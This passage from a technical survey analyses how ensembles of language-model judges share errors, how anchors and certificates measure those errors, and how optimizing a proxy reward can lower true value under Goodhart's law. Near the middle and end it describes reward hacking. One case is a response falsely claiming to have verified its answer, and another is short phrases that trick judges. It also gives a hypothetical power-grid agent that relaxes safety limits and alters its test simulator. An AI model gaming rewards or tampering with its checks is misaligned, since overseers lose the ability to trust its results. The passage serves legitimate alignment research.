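| Running example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| Large errors, nearly all shared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.48 |
| Small independent errors | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The last two panels have the same low level of disagreement, but one overstates the winner's value almost seven times as much as the other. The panel with the most disagreement has the second-smallest overstatement. Offsets also make disagreement harder to interpret, because a strict judge and a generous one disagree about every option's score even if they rank the options identically.

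Disagreement among the judges can still point to ambiguous questions, or to an option that a single judge badly overrates. But a developer who keeps only the cases where the judges agree will also keep the mistakes they all make, like the unanimous errors of Kohli's nine judges.

The same limit applies to people. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and 49.5% of the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other. The experiment measured how consistent the decisions were, but Arbuzov points out that it could not measure a bias shared by both committees. If both had favored fashionable topics, they would have agreed more often, and the conference's decisions would have looked more reliable.

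### Separating quality from shared error by assumption

The proof applies when the shared error can take any form. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids its conclusion by assuming that quality and shared errors affect the judges in different patterns. For example, length might sway some judges strongly and others hardly at all, while quality raises all the judges' scores.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it into two parts:

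inverse covariance = S − L

S is a matrix with few nonzero entries, which describe direct links between particular judges. L describes how a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. Its eigenvectors show how strongly each factor affects each judge. In the version for numerical scores, CARE assumes the strongest factor is quality and uses it to combine the scores. Another version, for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, divides the judges into three nearly independent groups and uses the pattern of scores across all three.

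CARE depends on identifying which factor represents quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality is the strongest source of variation shared by the judges, which is reasonable when some answers are much better than others. But if the options are nearly equal in quality, as the best responses to a prompt often are, most of the shared variation may be error, and CARE would then treat that error as quality. For cases in which the assumption may fail, they suggest using outside evidence in the form of a small set of human ratings.

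The proof that CARE can recover the factors from numerical scores also requires the factors to affect the judges in clearly different patterns. In the running example, the shared option error a_i raises every judge's score by the same amount, as true quality does, so the two would merge into a single factor and no choice of weights could separate them.

In practice many shared errors are uneven, so the method often helps. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets with human labels, using 11 to 20 language-model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, it always had the smallest error, on average 17% below the plain mean's. On the other six, the version for yes-or-no judgments always beat the plain mean, while the version for numerical scores beat it on three and did worse on three. On one dataset of human preferences, the numerical version was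 54% accurate, compared with 63% for the mean.

CARE also partly protected against phrases that trick judges into accepting wrong answers. When a response consisted only of "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. For "Solution", CARE still accepted 37%, compared with 56% for the vote. In Afrin and Shihab's smaller audit, CARE did not improve results.

### Anchors and their own errors

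An anchor is a measure of true quality from outside the group of estimators, such as a known answer, a program that checks the result or a careful human rating. If the anchor is exact, subtracting it from each score leaves that score's error, including the part the estimators share. Arbuzov describes how to separate the parts of this error for language-model judges. Asking one judge about the same case several times measures its noise, comparing its average score with the known answer measures its lasting bias, and comparing different judges' biases case by case shows what they share.

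Most tasks have no exact anchor, so researchers often use a stronger model's scores instead. Suppose the anchor's own error on an option is η, with variance τ² and no relation to the judges' errors. Each judge's measured error is then its true error minus η. All the judges' measured errors contain the same η, so

measured covariance between two judges' errors = σ_a² + τ²

The anchor's noise looks exactly like an error the judges share. In the running example, an anchor with τ² = 0.5 would raise the measured correlation between two judges from 0.50 to 0.67. The noise wouldn't change how much the judges disagree, so their disagreement can't be used to detect it.

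An anchor that makes the same mistakes as the judges has the opposite effect. If a stronger model also overrates long answers by 0.8 points, subtracting its scores removes that error along with the true value, and the judges appear to have no length bias. A correlation measured against one learned anchor may therefore be too high or too low.

Two anchors can remove the independent noise. Let ē be the error of the judges' average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the anchors' errors. If these three are unrelated and average zero,

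average of (ē − η₁) × (ē − η₂) = average of ē²

because all the products that involve η₁ or η₂ average zero. Afrin and Shihab tested this in a simulation with four judges, where the true variance of the average error was 0.625. With an anchor noise variance of 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

The correction fails if the two anchors make similar mistakes, so two language models are a poor choice. An exact checker and a learned model are more likely to have unrelated errors. Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models as anchors, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no exact answer. On the open-ended prompts, the choice of anchor greatly affected the measured regret, which was 4.0 with one and 7.3 with the other.

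### The cost of outside evidence

Afrin and Shihab also used two anchors to derive a guarantee, which they call a certificate, for how far a winner's score can exceed its value. For each test prompt, the method takes two responses and calculates the difference between their measured errors, once with each anchor. Taking a difference removes any offset. Half the average product of the two differences estimates the variance of the judges' average error between responses to a prompt. The method then adds a margin for the limited number of pairs m:

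margin = C₁ × C₂ × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible sizes of the two differences, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. In their test on school mathematics problems, one anchor was an exact check of the answer and the other was a reward model. With C₁ and C₂ both equal to 2, δ equal to 0.025 and 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically only 0.017. The resulting limit was too loose to add anything to the fact that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and this was true for all 855 combinations of judges, rules and numbers of responses.

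The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. Many of these pairs are needed because the margin must be guaranteed. The formula uses only the range of the scores, so it has to allow for rare, very large errors that 80 pairs might miss.

Rougher estimates need far fewer cases. If the correct answers are known exactly and two judges' errors are roughly normal, 80 cases are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 between those errors with a standard error of about 0.08. A developer could use that estimate to decide whether a second judge is worth using, but not to rule out rare disasters.

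Checking winners directly also takes relatively few comparisons. In the running example with one estimator, the winner's error has a standard deviation of 0.59 around its average of 1.54. Comparing about 140 winners with their true values would measure the average overstatement with a standard error of 0.05. A single noisy anchor is good enough if its errors average zero on the winners, because they cancel in the average instead of adding to a variance. An anchor with a noise variance of 1 would need about 540 winners for the same precision. But an anchor that overrates the winners for the same reason the estimator does would again hide part of the overstatement.

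### Testing the choice rather than the scores

Outside evidence can also mislead if it tests the wrong thing. The judge that Landesberg studied agreed with the reference scores much more closely across all responses than among responses to the same prompt. Given four responses to a prompt, it picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 prompts. The last column gives the improvement over a random choice as a percentage of the greatest possible improvement.

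| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are close because, if scores and true values are jointly normal, picking the highest score achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation between scores and true values within prompts. In the running example, where true values have variance 1, averaging an unlimited number of estimators raises this correlation only to 0.82, because the shared errors remain. The chosen option is then worth 1.26 out of a possible 1.54, which is also 82%.

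Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of possible improvement from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the good responses. Recalibrating the scores to match the reference scale more closely had little effect on the choices, because a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which response ranks highest.

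Landesberg's reference scores are imperfect, so a judge that shares their errors would look too good in all these tests. Part of the main judge's weakness came from rounding. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties became rare and it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. Among pairs that had tied despite different reference scores, it picked the better response 78.5% of the time when it made a choice. But in a stricter test with four responses and a limited computing budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

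## When selecting harder on a shared error lowers true value

If a shared error is unrelated to quality, the top-scoring option is worth less than its score but is still better on average than an option picked at random. Selecting the top-scoring option does worse than picking at random when the estimators overrate bad options so much more than good ones that higher scores go with lower quality. In that case, averaging more estimators makes the outcome worse.

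### The sign condition

Let q be an option's true value minus the average option's true value, and let σ_q² be its variance. The covariance cov(q, a) describes how the shared option error varies with quality, and it is negative if better options tend to have lower errors. Private errors are unrelated to quality. For the average score of M estimators, offsets aside,

covariance of score and quality = σ_q² + cov(q, a)

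variance of score = σ_q² + σ_a² + 2 × cov(q, a) + σ_c²/M

If quality and errors are jointly normal, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance. The winner's score is on average m_N standard deviations (sd) above the mean, so

winner's expected quality = m_N × (σ_q² + cov(q, a)) / sd(score)

The expected quality of the winner, the option with the highest estimate, is below average only when σ_q² + cov(q, a) is negative, where q is quality and a is the shared error. If the shared error is unrelated to quality, the winner is better than the average option on average, however large the error. If cov(q, a) is below −σ_q², the winner is worse than average, and adding options makes it worse still. This happens only when the shared error falls by more than one unit on average for each extra unit of quality, which is possible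 only if shared errors vary more than quality does.

Suppose careful answers are better but express doubt, and every estimator heavily penalizes doubt. The table shows the winner's expected quality when σ_q² = 1, σ_a² = 4 and σ_c² = 1.

| cov(q, a) | One estimator, 10 options | One estimator, 100 options | Unlimited estimators, 10 options | Unlimited estimators, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
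| 0 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.44 | −0.72 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

The number of estimators affects only sd(score), so averaging can't change the sign. Averaging removes private noise, so the choice follows the shared ranking more closely. This raises the winner's true value in the first two rows but lowers it in the last. With ten options and a covariance of −1.5, going from one estimator to an unlimited number reduces the overstatement from 3.11 to 2.72 but also lowers the winner's true value. A developer who tracked only the overstatement would think the ensemble had helped.

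A fairly small anchor can detect this problem. In the last row, one estimator's scores have a correlation of −0.29 with quality, and 100 responses of known quality would be enough to estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.09. Reward models rarely do this badly on ordinary responses, but most did on the pairs that Liu and colleagues chose because style and quality conflicted.

### Gains that turn into losses

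Under the normal model, harder selection either always helps or always hurts. In practice it can help at first and hurt later, because the relation between score and quality may differ among the highest scores.

Suppose 1% of a language model's responses contain a trick, such as a false claim to have verified the answer. Every estimator scores these responses 10, but their true value is −2. The other responses have normally distributed true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimators score them perfectly.

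| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average true value | −0.02 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.16 | −0.35 | −2.00 |

Best-of-10 works well because 10 responses usually include no trick. With best-of-100, at least one trick appears 63% of the time, and it is then always selected. Testing could easily miss this problem, because the correlation between score and quality across all responses is 0.55 and a random sample of 50 responses would contain no trick about 60% of the time. Adding more estimators would not help, since they all overrate the trick.

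For training with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general version of the sign condition:

change in true value = covariance of true value and exp(score/λ)/Z

The covariance is over the original model's outputs, and Z is the average of exp(score/λ). In the normal case this equals (σ_q² + cov(q, a))/λ, so it has the same sign as for best-of-n. In the trick example the sign depends on λ. For λ above about 0.05, average true value stays at or below 0.06, and at λ = 2 it is −0.92. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty, which would favour honest responses about 20 standard deviations better than average, but no language model would produce these in practice. Training does worse than best-of-10 here because exponential weights depend on how high a score is, while best-of-n uses only its rank.

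Selecting harder on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, keeps raising the true reward when the proxy's errors are independent and normal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that true reward inevitably declines under aggressive optimization of a proxy, but that can't hold for every proxy.

### Experiments with a synthetic true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall using the gold-model design that Coste and colleagues later adopted. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the choices of a 6-billion-parameter gold model, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward closely followed

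best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it disappears. Under these formulas, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer.

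If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, so such noise can't be the only error. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, for which learned trends such as "longer is better" may no longer hold.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human comparisons in a single step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests these algorithms with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fits the results well, but a quadratic function of d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

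More training data delays the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached. This maximum grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

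They also prove a limit for normally distributed true values. If K is the KL divergence, C the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt, then

gain in true value ≤ σ_q × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pC)))

With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data-dependent part of the limit by only 37%. In the proof that gains of this order are achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so it assigns the average value to any response the data don't cover. Optimizing too hard against such a proxy brings neither further gain nor loss. Real reward models, however, give high scores to some responses their data don't cover, so optimizing too hard against them can lower true value.

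Experiments that use a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment show that optimization can go too far even when the labels contain no human mistakes. But these experiments count the gold model's own biases as quality, so real quality may start to fall before the gold score does. The gold model may also be unreliable on unusual responses, so a falling gold score doesn't prove that the responses got worse. Gao and colleagues add that human raters can be fooled too, as when a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

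Tasks with exact answers give clearer evidence of harm. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing "python", and the model became far worse at arithmetic than it was before training.

### Disappointment or catastrophe

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional form, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal form, the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme values, as in the trick example. In the causal form, the proxy is a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the proxy. People disagree about the danger of strong optimization largely because they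 have different views of which form matters most.

On one view, errors in a proxy remove only part of the expected gain. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, write that when values and errors are normally distributed, the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed". *All I know is Goodhart* argues that if the true value is equally likely to be above or below the proxy by any given amount, the proxy is the best available estimate, and maximizing it is the right choice. To expect harm, we must know something more about the error. For example, a nail factory that maximizes its output of straight pieces of metal will probably make few usable nails, because plain metal is easier to produce.

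Kwa and Thomas also show that the optimistic result depends on how common extreme errors are. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. A very high score therefore most likely combines moderately high quality with a moderately large error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, a very high score is almost always due to error alone. In that case, expected quality rises at first as selection gets stronger, but eventually falls back to the average.

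A KL penalty doesn't always prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They also show that if extreme errors are common, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the original. Suppose the chance of an error above t is exp(−√t). Shifting one output in 100,000 to errors above 100 million adds about 1,000 to the average reward, but at most 0.1 to the KL divergence. The other outputs don't change, so the average true value hardly changes.

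One reply to *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending up no better than without optimization is hardly a catastrophe, because "it's where we started from". The authors answered that the word came from "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for losing a learned skill. They agreed that selection can't do worse than average if errors are independent of quality, and that the extremal form is more important overall. Another reply called independence implausible, since a proxy may follow the goal in familiar situations and diverge from it elsewhere. For example, a proposal written to manipulate its judges would break the usual link between ratings and quality.

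Errors can depend on quality even if they average zero at every quality level. In an example from the same discussion, quality is standard normal, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options within one unit of the average and are zero for all others. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores go to mediocre options with lucky errors, and the selected options' average quality levels off at 1. (The comment gives the limit as zero, but selection still favours the better of the mediocre options.) With the same noise at every quality level, average quality would grow without limit. Scoring the best options more accurately therefore removes most of the gain, because they need lucky errors of their own to outscore mediocre options that have them.

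The more pessimistic position is that strong optimizers actively find the errors. Yudkowsky calls this Goodhart's curse, and Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* says that optimizing a proxy U for the true value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". In an early example, IBM paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse measure of their work. Averaging shrinks the errors that only one estimator makes, so the errors left for an optimizer to find are mostly shared. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this on a small scale when training amplified biases that every ensemble member shared.

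Optimizing less reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, as one participant points out in the discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*. It also limits the possible harm. Whatever the relation between score and quality, best-of-n cannot lower average quality by more than (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations, which is 2.1 for ten responses and 7.0 for a hundred. This limit is less reassuring if the original model occasionally writes disastrous responses, because they increase the standard deviation.

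### What a catastrophe requires beyond correlation

Even when errors are perfectly correlated, the option with the highest estimate is still better than average if the errors are unrelated to quality, so the claim that harder selection lowers true value needs further premises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives one precise set. A highly capable agent knows the effects of its actions and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Nearly all possible outcomes have a true value close to zero, well below that of the present situation. The values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can reach.

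They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the value of a typical outcome and that of the present situation. To avoid this, the reward must contain a minimum amount of information about the true values:

information ≥ D / p

p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how far the threshold is above the value of a typical outcome. If the threshold is 0.5 and the typical value, with an allowance for its variation, is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be needed. If p is one in a billion, at least 2.3 billion would be needed.

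Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater, because describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But they don't measure these quantities, and their independence assumption may overstate the difficulty, since it means that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They also analyse groups of outcomes with identical values, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous if each group is hard to reach.

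Whether harder selection lowers true value depends on the starting point as well as the errors. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but start from a random choice among possible responses, so selecting on a proxy with too little information at worst brings no gain. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the present situation is much better than a typical outcome, and an agent that optimizes an uninformative reward loses that advantage. The critics of the word "catastrophic" had in mind a starting point that was safe because the system could do little. Kwa and Thomas's side replied that for a very capable system, the equivalent of no optimization might be putting the world into a random state.

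The optimizer must also be able to reach the harmful outcomes. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. It could relax the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code, which would reduce recorded outages but risk a major blackout. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this. There is little experimental evidence on how the danger grows with ability. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. However, they tested only these two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

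Finally, the reward must stay fixed while the agent exploits it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it with new human feedback as the agent acts. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold reward if α and β stayed the same in every round. New feedback helps only if it reveals the error, and raters who shared the reward model's mistake would keep rewarding it.
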